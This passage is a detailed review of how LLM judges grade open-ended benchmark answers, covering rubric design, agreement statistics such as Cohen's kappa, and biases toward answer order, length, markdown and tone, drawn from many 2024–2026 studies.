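In pairwise choice, the grader sees two replies and picks the better one. Many people find this easier than choosing a number. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, describes a test in which comparing answers in pairs recovered the order of three quality levels better than rubric scores did. But a pairwise choice doesn't show whether either reply is good. The heart reply could beat a muddled paragraph about blood pressure even though it names the wrong valves.

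Here is how the heart reply might fare under three of these methods:

| Method | Judgements | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Score per criterion, 1 to 5, equal weights | Coherence 5, relevance 5, accuracy 2; the average is 4, three-quarters of the way up the scale | 75% |
| Weighted checklist | Pressure (weight 3) met, correct valves (4) not met, vibrations (3) met | 60% |
| Comparison with the reference under LHMKE's rules | Contains a clear knowledge error | 0% |

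The three graders' marks differ because the designers set different penalties for the same fault, not because any grader made a mistake. All three would agree that the reply has the wrong valves and is otherwise fine.

### Stopping good writing from hiding errors

One remedy is to give accuracy more weight. If accuracy counts for half of the mark and coherence and relevance for a quarter each, the heart reply's mark falls from 75% to 62.5%. That still seems high for an answer that would mislead a medical student.

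Adding a penalty criterion with weight −4 for naming the wrong valves would cut the checklist mark from 60% to 20%. The designer should be careful with such a penalty, because the reply has already lost 4 points for not naming the right valves and would lose 4 more for the same mistake.

A cap limits the total score, however good the rest of the answer is. LHMKE caps partly correct answers at half marks. Under the strictest version, in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), an answer passes only if it meets every criterion on the list. This suits tasks where one error makes the whole answer unusable, but it gives the heart reply the same result as a blank answer.

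A weight used at one stage of the calculation may also be dropped at the next. OmniBench's "basic" score for each answer gives factuality half the weight and splits the rest between completeness and relevance. But the overall score in its results table is a plain average of seven qualities, including richness and inspiration, so factuality counts for a seventh. Of seven AI applications tested with web access and extended reasoning, DeepSeek came first overall but sixth on factuality. Perplexity came first on factuality and fifth overall. Someone who wants an application for looking up facts could choose the wrong one by relying on the overall ranking.

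### LHMKE's judge, a case from 2024

Liu and colleagues used GPT-4, by then already a year old, to mark the open-ended questions in LHMKE. Their prompt presents the reference answer as "Answer 1", which is completely correct and always scores 10. The model's reply is "Answer 2". The judge explains its evaluation first and then gives both scores, following these standards:

| Answer 2 | Score |
|---|---|
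| Answers correctly or matches the reference's main points exactly, with no errors of detail | 10 |
| Partly answers the question or partly matches the reference | 0 to 5 |
| Lacks important details or knowledge points | 0 to 3 |
| Is irrelevant or inconsistent with the reference, has a clear knowledge error, or copies much of the question | 0 |

The standards define nothing between 5 and 10. An excellent answer with one small slip doesn't qualify for 10, so the judge has to give it 5 or less, or decide for itself what an 8 means. The categories also overlap. The heart reply partly matches the reference, which allows up to 5, but it also contains a clear knowledge error, which requires a 0. The table of marks above assumes that the stricter rule applies, although the prompt doesn't specify this.

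The same standards apply to essays, where they fit badly. One LHMKE item asks for an essay of at least 1,000 Chinese characters about making use of spare time, but its reference answer is three sentences long, so no essay of the required length could match it "exactly".

Liu and colleagues tested several automatic graders on 100 answers that three postgraduates had also scored. They measured rank correlation, which is 1 if two graders put the answers in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated.

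| Grader | Average mark out of 10 | Rank correlation with the postgraduates |
|---|---|---|
| Three postgraduates | 2.76 | – |
| ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with the reference | 2.74 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 with the scoring standards | 5.92 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4 without the scoring standards | 6.83 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4 with the scoring standards | 5.00 | 0.70 |
| Two GPT-4 judges, the second reviewing the first | 5.03 | 0.71 |

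ROUGE-1 gave almost the same average score as the postgraduates but ranked the answers poorly. GPT-4 ranked them much better but scored them far too generously. The written standards lowered GPT-4's average by 1.83 points, which still left it 2.24 points above the postgraduates' average, and did not improve its ranking. Adding a second GPT-4 judge doubled the cost and changed the results very little.

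Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4 with the standards as the judge, which was reasonable given the alternatives. A judge that inflates every model's score equally does little harm to a ranking. But a score of 50% from this judge does not mean that a person would have given the model half marks.

### One call or many

Later studies have tested whether a judge does better with the whole rubric at once or with one piece at a time. The largest comparison of methods here comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tried five methods:

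- **Single rubric:** the judge reads the full rubric and gives a mark in one call.
- **Metaprompting:** a language model first rewrites the rubric to make it more detailed.
- **List of items:** the judge decides yes or no on each required item in a separate call, and a program adds up the results.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model splits the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and a program sets their weights using artificial examples.
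- **Prompt optimisation:** a program called DSPy adjusts the prompt to reduce errors on artificial examples.

The researchers compared five judges' marks with experts' marks on four datasets. The table shows the average gap between GPT-4.1's marks and the experts', as a percentage of the scale. The researchers ran decomposition only on the first two datasets and the list of items only on the last two, so those two methods share a column.

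| Dataset | Single rubric | Metaprompting | Decomposition or list of items | Prompt optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE: 235 school essays | 13.4 | 13.1 | 13.6 | 20.2 |
| HarmBench: 596 replies to harmful requests | 9.8 | 43.6 | 23.5 | 46.9 |
| BioTAQ: 48 long biology answers | 12.0 | 12.9 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| TwistDNA: 70 logs of AI agents ordering DNA | 3.8 | 13.3 | 8.6 | 18.8 |

Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default, and the advice seems sound for these judges. The elaborate methods usually made the grading worse, and when they helped, the gain was mostly small. But some of the worst figures may be due to broken prompts rather than the methods. On TwistDNA, for example, prompt optimisation gave four judges exactly the same error of 18.8%, which would happen if the new prompt led all four to give every log the same mark.

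The results are also weaker evidence against checklists than they first appear. On BioTAQ, where experts had written a list of required items for each question, marking the items separately reduced the error for three of the five judges. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, the two strongest OpenAI models in the test, did slightly better with the whole list in one prompt. On PERSUADE, the experts had given each essay one overall mark, so a judge that uses their rubric in the same way has an advantage over one that adds up subcriteria the experts never used. The five judges were also older models without extended reasoning, so the comparison is worth repeating with current ones.

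Rao and Callison-Burch do the opposite in Autorubric, grading each criterion in a separate call. They tested it on 100 chatbot conversations with six criteria, using Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. Its yes/no verdict on factual accuracy matched the reference label 87% of the time. On the four criteria with graded scales, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it chose the exact level only 38–58% of the time but came within one level 85–93% of the time. Its scores were also too high overall, by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

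Scoring each criterion separately revealed a fault that a single score would have hidden. The judge caught 70% of the replies that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. However, a language model wrote both the conversations and the reference labels, and only half of them had a second round of labelling. The test also had just one yes/no criterion, factual accuracy, so we can't tell whether yes/no verdicts are easier in general or whether factual accuracy was easy to judge here.

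A second test used 1,240 student answers to four university chemistry questions, which people had marked using 27 yes/no criteria. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human verdicts 78.0% of the time, and 80.7% after seeing five marked examples. RoBERTa, a much older and smaller model that other researchers had trained on this dataset, had reached 86.8%. If a benchmark already has hundreds of marked answers to the same questions, a specialised grader may still be better.

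ProfBench shows which kinds of criteria are hard for a judge. Wang, Jung and colleagues measured judges' agreement with the experts on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to criteria the answer met and criteria it didn't. GPT-4.1 scored 79.8 on criteria about finding the right information, 74.4 on reasoning and 65.8 on style. Style criteria can require careful checking. For example, one requires every stock price and equity value to have two decimal places, so the judge has to find and check them all. Judges that reasoned at length before answering usually did much better on style.

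Wang, Jung and colleagues finally chose OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, which scored 78.7 across all criteria. Many of its mistakes cancelled out, so its total for each of the three test models was still within 1.3 percentage points of the total from the experts' verdicts.

Autorubric and ProfBench both show that marking by separate criteria is workable and makes errors easier to find. Neither reports results for the same judge giving one overall mark, so they don't contradict RAND's results. The studies suggest that good criteria matter more than the number of calls to the judge. Nagl's survey supports this, since a rubric written for the particular task did more than anything else to make LLM judges agree with human graders.

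### What rubrics cost and what they leave out

Good criteria take experts a long time to write. Each ProfBench task took an expert 10 to 20 hours, which included inventing the task, writing 15 to 60 criteria and marking three replies. The 80 tasks therefore took 800 to 1,600 hours, not counting reviewers' time. The reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. By contrast, running the chosen judge on half of the dataset cost only $0.70.

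Language models can write criteria more cheaply. For OmniBench, several models answered each question, another merged their answers into a standard answer, and a model turned that into a checklist for people to review. A mistake shared by most of the models could get through this process. The criteria may also favour the model that wrote them. Wang, Jung and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark, DeepResearch-Bench, whose criteria and reference answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. That model scored more than 97% of the available marks on all four of the benchmark's dimensions.

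Even careful experts can't list every possible error in advance. Suppose the heart reply had named the right valves but added that the sound is loudest over the right shoulder. This is false, but no item on the checklist concerns it, so the reply would score 100%. OmniBench has a judge extract such claims from the answer and check each one by searching the web. For questions that also have a factual checklist, this check counts for 30% of the factuality score and the checklist for 70%. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* separately reports how many flaws a rubric catches that its author had not planned for.

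Rubrics can also be unfair to good answers that their writers didn't expect. If a checklist for an essay on stethoscopes and portable ultrasound includes "concludes that stethoscopes are still useful", an excellent essay that argues the opposite loses the point. Nagl notes that German examination law forbids examiners to mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong. The law also forbids counting an error twice, so if a student makes one wrong decision early on and then reasons correctly from it, the examiner should not penalise each later step. Most checklists don't allow for this because they treat every item as independent. Nagl found no study that had tested an automatic grader of legal answers on either problem.

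## How far graders of open-ended answers agree

Before relying on an LLM judge, benchmark designers usually have the judge and some people grade the same answers, then measure how closely the grades agree. Agreement can look excellent or poor for the same set of grades, depending on which statistic is used.

### Three ways to measure agreement

Percent agreement is the share of answers to which two graders give the same mark. In this invented example, graders A and B each pass or fail 100 answers:

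| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| A fails | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

A and B agree on 85 answers, so percent agreement is 85%. But both pass most answers, so they would often agree even if they graded at random. If A passed a random 88 answers and B a random 87, they would both pass 76.56% of the answers on average (0.88 × 0.87) and both fail 1.56% (0.12 × 0.13). They would therefore agree on 78.12% of the answers by chance.

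*Cohen's kappa* measures how far the graders improved on chance, as a share of the largest improvement possible:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here κ is (0.85 − 0.7812)/(1 − 0.7812), or about 0.31. Kappa works like Scott's π, from the answer-matching study, except that π uses the two graders' average pass rate instead of each grader's own.

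The low kappa points to a real problem. A failed 12 answers and B failed 13, but only five answers failed with both. Someone looking for the bad answers would get quite different results from the two graders.

Kappa also depends on the share of answers that pass. If A and B had each passed half of the answers and still agreed on 85%, kappa would be 0.70. Many papers, including *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian university entrance questions, call values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher ones "almost perfect". These labels are the same whatever the share of passing answers, even though a judge may get a low kappa simply because nearly all the answers in the sample deserved the same mark.

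Rank correlation, which the LHMKE study used, compares only how graders order the answers from worst to best. If one grader gives three answers marks of 2, 4 and 6 out of 10 and another gives them 7, 8 and 9, the rank correlation is a perfect 1, even though none of the marks match.

In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), DeShong, Kannan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol use a five-level scale to score feedback that small models had written for dental hygiene students. Percent agreement and rank correlation led to different conclusions.

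| Quality | Identical scores | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 91.8% | 0.56 |
| Correctness | 43.9% | 0.58 |

The judges gave identical scores more than twice as often for relevance as for correctness, but their rank correlation was no higher. Each judge gave full marks for relevance to more than 90% of the answers, so most of their scores would have matched anyway. On correctness, GPT-6.1 Sol was much stricter, giving full marks to 29% of the answers compared with Claude's 54%. The two judges ranked the answers similarly but often gave different scores. No dental expert had marked the answers, so neither statistic shows whether the judges were right.

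### LLMEval's comparison of people and GPT-4 in 2023

For LLMEval, Zhang and colleagues collected 243,337 marks from 2,186 people and 57,511 from GPT-4. The first round, in May 2023, tested 12 models on 453 questions. On-site graders gave each answer one to three stars for each of five qualities, while crowd workers and members of the public chose the better of two answers. GPT-4 graded answers in both ways. The second round, in June and July, tested 20 models on the LLMEval-2 questions and used only star ratings.

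In the first round, GPT-4's ranking of the 12 models had a correlation of 0.95 with the human ranking when both gave star ratings, and 0.90 when both compared pairs. These figures measure agreement on the order of the models, not on individual answers, and many disagreements about individual answers cancel out over 453 questions. The models also differed a lot in quality, so even a crude grader would have got much of the order right.

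Zhang and colleagues also calculated an "accuracy" for each grader, the share of its marks that were less than one standard deviation from the average mark. GPT-4 scored 0.908 when it gave star ratings, slightly above the on-site graders' average of 0.892, but only 0.688 when it compared pairs. The comparison with people slightly favors GPT-4, because its own marks went into the average. The on-site graders also had a reason to conform, since they knew they would lose part of their pay if they disagreed with others too often. Members of the public did worst, and the least consistent of them repeated their own verdict only 30% of the time.

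The second round is more relevant to mixed benchmarks because it separated objective from subjective items. Zhang and colleagues found a large gap between human and GPT-4 accuracy marks on 37.05% of subjective items and 12.98% of objective ones. They concluded that GPT-4 and people agree less on subjective questions. But the two percentages come from different scales and cut-offs:

| Mark | Apparent maximum | Size of gap counted | Share of items |
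|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, subjective items | 5 | 2 or more | 37.05% |
| Accuracy, subjective items | 5 | 4 or more | 6.99% |
| Correctness, objective items | 3 | 3 or more | 12.98% |

An objective answer was either right or wrong, so a gap of 3 means that one grader accepted it and the other rejected it. A subjective answer could also be partly correct, so a gap of 2 may only separate "partly correct" from "completely correct". Near-total contradictions were less common for subjective items (6.99%) than for objective ones (12.98%).

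The objective items allow a slightly better comparison, because graders marked each answer's explanation separately. People and GPT-4 differed by at least one point on 24.98% of these explanations, about twice the rate for the answers themselves, although the cut-off was again looser. LLMEval's figures are therefore weak evidence that open-ended work is harder to agree on, though the idea is plausible.

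When two answers in LLMEval differed by at least 300 characters, GPT-4 and people both chose the longer one in about 85% of the pairs where they picked a winner. Across all such pairs, including draws, GPT-4 chose the longer answer 78.8% of the time and people chose it 51.4% of the time. Zhang and colleagues took this as evidence that GPT-4 was more biased towards long answers, but the difference arose because people called 39.8% of the pairs a draw and GPT-4 only 7.6%. A preference for longer answers isn't necessarily a bias either, since the longer answer may have been better.

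### Percent agreement and kappa for 21 judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran the largest recent test of judges' agreement with human labels. They tested 21 judges, released between April 2024 and March 2026, on three existing sets of paired answers and collected about 541,000 judgements. The gap in this table is percent agreement minus 100 times kappa.

| Test set | What the labels record | Average gap | Range of kappa |
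|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Which answer human experts preferred | 39 points | 0.38–0.51 |
| JudgeBench | Which answer is objectively correct | 24 points | 0.27–0.88 |
| RewardBench | Which answer the dataset marks as the better one | 10 points | 0.62–0.90 |

On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa (multiplied by 100) was 33 to 42 points below its percent agreement with the experts. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, at only 0.51, although it agreed with the experts 84.9% of the time.

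Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between 85% agreement and a kappa of about 0.48 on MT-Bench to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. They put chance agreement at about one third, since a label can be "A", "B" or "tie". At that rate, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Ties probably explain part of the remaining gap. The percentages leave out every pair that the experts called a tie, but kappa seems to include them, so a judge that picks a winner in a tied pair lowers its kappa but not its percent agreement. Norman and colleagues' advice to report kappa alongside the percentage is still good, but both should cover the same answers.

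How well a judge agreed with the labels depended on the test set. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.49 on MT-Bench, where the labels are people's preferences, and 0.88 on JudgeBench, where they mark correctness. Llama 3.3 70B's kappa fell from 0.47 on MT-Bench to 0.28 on JudgeBench, and its rank among the judges fell from 5th to 20th. A judge that does well on one kind of item may do poorly on another, so benchmark designers need to validate it on a sample from their own benchmark or a very similar one.

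### Consistent judges that disagree with people

Norman and colleagues also had 17 of the judges mark the same pairs three to five times. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, scoring 0.992 on MT-Bench (1 means identical verdicts every time). But when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, Qwen changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and changed its verdict on 12% and 22%. Both judges' verdicts were highly repeatable but depended partly on the order of the answers.

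Only these two judges had both a repeatability above 0.95 and a position bias above the researchers' threshold. Claude Opus 4.6 was also highly repeatable and changed its verdict on only 4% and 2% of pairs after a swap. The researchers switched off or limited extended reasoning in the models that had it, so the same models might do better in normal use.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found an even larger difference between how well judges agreed with themselves and how well they agreed with people. Nine people and two small language models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, and each model scored every answer three times.

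| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average excess over the human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Human disagreement can't explain these low correlations, because the nine people's scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.53 with each other, higher than either judge's correlation with people. Someone who checked only whether the judges agreed with each other would have overestimated how well each one agreed with people.

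The judges agreed with people more on factual questions, where their correlations were 0.59 and 0.68, than on writing, where they were only 0.16 and 0.13. The judges were small models from 2024, and all the answers came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. We therefore can't infer much from these figures about how well a strong judge would mark a strong model. They do show that repeating a judge's marking can't replace comparing its marks with people's.

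### How far people agree with each other

Tiwari's nine annotators agreed unusually often. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each worked with a chatbot on three tasks: recreating a target image, writing a message to an employer and inventing funny phrases from sets of initials. GPT-5 graded the results. To check its grades, three members of the researchers' lab rated 54 submissions for each task on the same four-part rubric.

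The average rank correlation between two raters was 0.39 for the images, 0.28 for the messages and 0.23 for the phrases. Morabito and colleagues call human agreement the "practical ceiling" for a judge, since we can't reasonably expect a judge to agree with people more than people agree with each other. They attribute the low correlations to the subjectivity of the tasks rather than to an unreliable judge.

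This argument is flawed because GPT-5's correlation for the images was 0.58, well above the supposed ceiling. GPT-5 could exceed it because the researchers compared the raters with each other in pairs but compared GPT-5 with the average of all three. Averaging removes some of each rater's quirks and makes a high correlation easier to reach.

We can estimate a fairer ceiling for a judge's correlation with the raters. Suppose each rater's marks reflect a view shared by all the raters plus independent individual variation, and any two raters' marks correlate at *r*. A judge that captured the shared view perfectly would correlate at √(3*r*/(1 + 2*r*)) with the average of three raters. We apply this standard formula to Morabito and colleagues' figures in the last column below.

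| Task | Two raters | GPT-5 and the average rater | Perfect judge and the average rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Message | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Funny phrases | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.68 |

These estimates are rough, because 54 submissions is a small sample and the formula is only approximate for rank correlations. Still, GPT-5 fell so far short on the messages and phrases that the raters' disagreement can't fully explain it. On the messages, part of the shortfall may be because GPT-5 saw the job advertisement and the raters didn't. A message that mostly repeats the advertisement might impress someone who hasn't read it.

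*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* makes a fairer comparison by measuring both how well people agree with each other and how well LLM judges agree with people. Three people and five LLM judges marked the same answers to questions about culture. On task quality, the judges' agreement with people was 88% of people's agreement with each other. On two more subjective rubrics, it was 58% and 66%. People still shared some standards on those rubrics, but the judges matched them less closely.

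### Error or difference of opinion

Low agreement between Morabito and colleagues' raters could come from differences in taste or from mistakes, and a single correlation doesn't separate the two. For example, one of the better phrases for the initials C R T W was "Cats Request Tuna Weekends". Two careful raters can disagree about how funny it is without either being wrong. But the rubric also covers whether the phrase makes sense and fits the letters, and a rater who said it didn't fit the letters would be mistaken.

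One way to separate them is to ask graders about specific attributes as well as the overall winner. *JudgeProfile* (2026) did this with seven human graders and 21 pairs of answers, selected because people disagreed about them. The graders agreed on the overall winner 57.6% of the time but on individual attributes 92.8% of the time. This suggests that they mostly saw the same strengths and weaknesses but weighted them differently, which is a legitimate difference of opinion. However, the sample is small, and neither percentage is corrected for chance agreement.

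LLM judges in the same study also agreed more on attributes than on winners, but not on every attribute. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on harmfulness 91.5% of the time, on whether the final answer was correct 66.0%, and on factual accuracy 64.2%. Two judges who disagree about whether an answer is correct can't both be right, so at least some of this disagreement is error.

Gaps in the marking rules can also cause disagreement. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and three LLMs marked 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. The examiners' average kappa was 0.47 and the LLMs' was 0.71, using a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Nagl's survey lists a similar value, 0.49, for experts marking answers to Swiss law exams.

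Most of the difference in the Thai study came from three answers that raised a point the marking rules didn't cover. Without those three, agreement was 0.73 among the examiners and 0.79 among the LLMs on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can handle more than two graders. The LLMs mostly treated the uncovered point the same way while the examiners differed, but that doesn't mean the LLMs were right. The obvious remedy is to add a rule for that point.

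When a disagreement is a matter of opinion, averaging the marks or taking a majority vote discards information. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that disagreement between experts is part of what researchers should study, and cites earlier work showing that majority votes can erase important differences between annotators. The choice of annotators also matters. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found large disagreements between groups of annotators on individual items, which rankings of only a few models can hide.

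People often disagree when labelling even ordinary chatbot conversations. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each of the chatbot's turns, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of them. A judge that gave yes/no verdicts matched the winning label 80% of the time when three or four people had chosen it, and 75.5% when only two had. The paper treats human disagreement as a measure of difficulty, which seems reasonable, but greater disagreement lowered this judge's match rate only modestly.

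### Where agreement is high

Several other studies from 2026 report much better agreement. Graders in *BLUEX v2* decide whether an exam answer meets each yes/no criterion on a list. *EUDAIMONIA* checks whether a chatbot's reply commits one named violation, and *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* checks whether a piece of reasoning meets a given criterion. In *Beyond Case Law*, graders compare answers to legal questions with official answers. *LexRubric* uses criteria written by legal experts, and *DeepSurvey* tests a judge of machine-written literature surveys.

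| Study | Judge–human agreement | Judge–human kappa | Human–human kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* | 89.3% | 0.76 | – |
| *Beyond Case Law* | 88.3% | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 86.7% | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| *BLUEX v2* | 87.0% and 89.5% | 0.64 and 0.69 | 0.82 |
| *DeepSurvey* | – | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| *LexRubric* | 79.4% | 0.59 | – |

The kappa of 0.74 for *Beyond Case Law* was calculated from the paper's published counts. Its 88.3% agreement is only slightly higher than the 85% in the invented example, where kappa was 0.31. Kappa is much higher for the legal answers because people rejected 28% of them, so chance would have produced only 55% agreement, compared with 78% in the example.

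Kappa doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* was too strict. It rejected 15% of the answers people had accepted but accepted only 3% of those they had rejected. In *BLUEX v2*, the judge's mistakes were mostly on the lenient side.

Most of these studies gave the graders a narrow question and something definite to check the answer against. LLMEval has some evidence that this helps people too. Human graders gave 9.79% higher marks on average when they didn't have answer hints, probably because they missed factual errors.

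The pattern is similar in medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which LLM judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time (median 83%). Agreement was 89% in a study that checked individual factual statements in hospital records, and 73% in one that judged mental-health counselling with a more subjective rubric. These percentages aren't corrected for chance agreement, which could explain part of the difference.

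Agreement can vary just as much within one study. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) looked at replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. The majority verdict of three LLM judges had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus. For individual criteria, kappa ranged from 0.97 for "No Referral" to 0.34 for "Embellishes". A grader can search a reply for a referral, but has to interpret the reply to decide whether it embellishes. A user of this benchmark could trust the "No Referral" marks much more than the "Embellishes" marks, but the overall kappa doesn't show this difference.

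Some high agreement figures also depend on who the graders were. In *Beyond Case Law* and *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, two of each paper's own authors did the human grading, and they presumably knew exactly what the marking standard meant. Outside graders might have agreed less.

The set-up matters even more in *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 653 questions with images from Korean online forums. Four LLM judges marked 250 answers with checklists of one to five points and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.867. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.82 with people, but the four people rated how appropriate the judge's marks were instead of marking the answers themselves. It is easier to accept a reasonable-looking mark than to arrive at the same one independently, so the 0.82 isn't comparable with the other figures.

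Choi and colleagues also removed questions that seemed too subjective or impossible to verify before they built the benchmark. This is sensible for a test of whether models can identify an object or fix a software fault, but it means we can't infer from the high agreement how well the same judges would mark the removed questions.

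## Systematic errors of LLM judges and what reduces them

An LLM judge's errors can be random or consistently in one direction, and adding questions to a benchmark reduces only the effect of the random ones. For illustration, suppose a judge's mark for each answer is typically 20 points out of 100 too high or too low, at random. Over *n* answers, the typical error in a model's average score is 20/√*n*, which is 2 points for 100 answers and 0.2 points for 10,000. If the judge also adds 3 points to any answer with bullet points, a model that always uses them has its average raised by 3 points, however many questions the benchmark has.

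Most of the errors below can also change a ranking, because they favour some models over others.

### Order of presentation

Norman and colleagues' order-swapping test showed that a judge's verdict can depend on which of two answers it reads first. Earlier research cited in *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) found that order matters most when the answers are close in quality, probably because the judge then has little else to base its verdict on.

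Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the order of the answers in 439 pairs. They also repeated each prompt unchanged to measure how often verdicts changed by chance, and subtracted those changes. After this subtraction, two judges from 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, changed 37 and 21 verdicts per 100, respectively. Five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, changed at most 6 per 100.

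Other recent tests found much larger effects. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the same position in both orders for 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs of summaries, and for 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such pairs. Norman and colleagues also found that position bias differed by a factor of almost 100 between judges.

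The usual remedy for position bias is to have the judge compare the two answers in both orders and record a tie if its verdicts conflict. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured how this changed five judges' agreement with the correct or human-preferred verdict on MT-Bench, which contains ordinary chatbot answers, and LLMBar, which contains pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially attractive.

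| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both orders | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |

Swapping the order of the answers and recording a tie when the two verdicts conflict seems to make judges worse on LLMBar, because a tie is always wrong there and some of the discarded verdicts were right. This matters less for ranking models. If a tie counts as half a win for each model, the result is the same as averaging the results from the two orders, and a judge that always chooses the first answer gives neither model an advantage.

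### Length

LLMEval found that GPT-4 prefers long answers, but this alone doesn't show bias, because longer answers may contain more information. A better test is to add words to an answer without adding information and see whether the judge prefers the longer version.

Soumik's test had 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but contained no new facts. Each judge's length score is the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer (−0.12). All five judges could tell when extra length was useful. They preferred a complete answer to a version cut to about 40% of its length in 88–100% of cases.

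Lukassen and colleagues tested five judges from 2026 and found that they tend to penalise padding. When the researchers padded the better answer, all five judges switched to the other one often enough to count as biased. Some of these switches may be reasonable, since padding can make an answer less clear.

An evaluator can also adjust for length after the judging. One method fits an equation that predicts the judge's choices from the two models being compared and the difference in length, and uses it to estimate how often each model would win if the answers were equally long. The adjustment must be estimated separately for each judge, because some prefer long answers and others short ones. It may also remove credit a model deserves for thoroughness. Soumik didn't test this method. None of the remedies in that study, including order swapping, rubrics and step-by-step reasoning, reduced length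 bias in every judge.

### Formatting and tone

Formatting had a larger effect than length on most of Soumik's judges. The test compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold text and bullet points. On the same kind of scale, the bias toward markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

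Markdown may simply be easier to read. To check, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs, and they chose markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four LLM judges 73–97%. The sample is small, but the gap between the people and those four judges is large. Judges may have learned to associate tidy formatting with good answers.

Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict reduced the preference from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. Soumik also recommends converting all answers to the same format before judging. This should remove the problem, except on questions where a table or list is part of a good answer.

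Tone still affects the newest judges. Lukassen and colleagues took pairs of correct answers, one clearer than the other, and padded an answer or rewrote it in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. Averaged over these tests, GPT-6.1 Sol chose the clearer answer 77% of the time, down from 94%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose it 84% of the time, down from 97%. An emotional rewrite can also make an answer less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop. The study didn't test a confident tone, which is probably more common in chatbot answers than an angry one.

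Adding invented citations to the better answer also influenced the 2026 judges. The researchers point out that distrusting a made-up source may be good judgement, so the test would need real citations to show a bias.

### The judge's own answers

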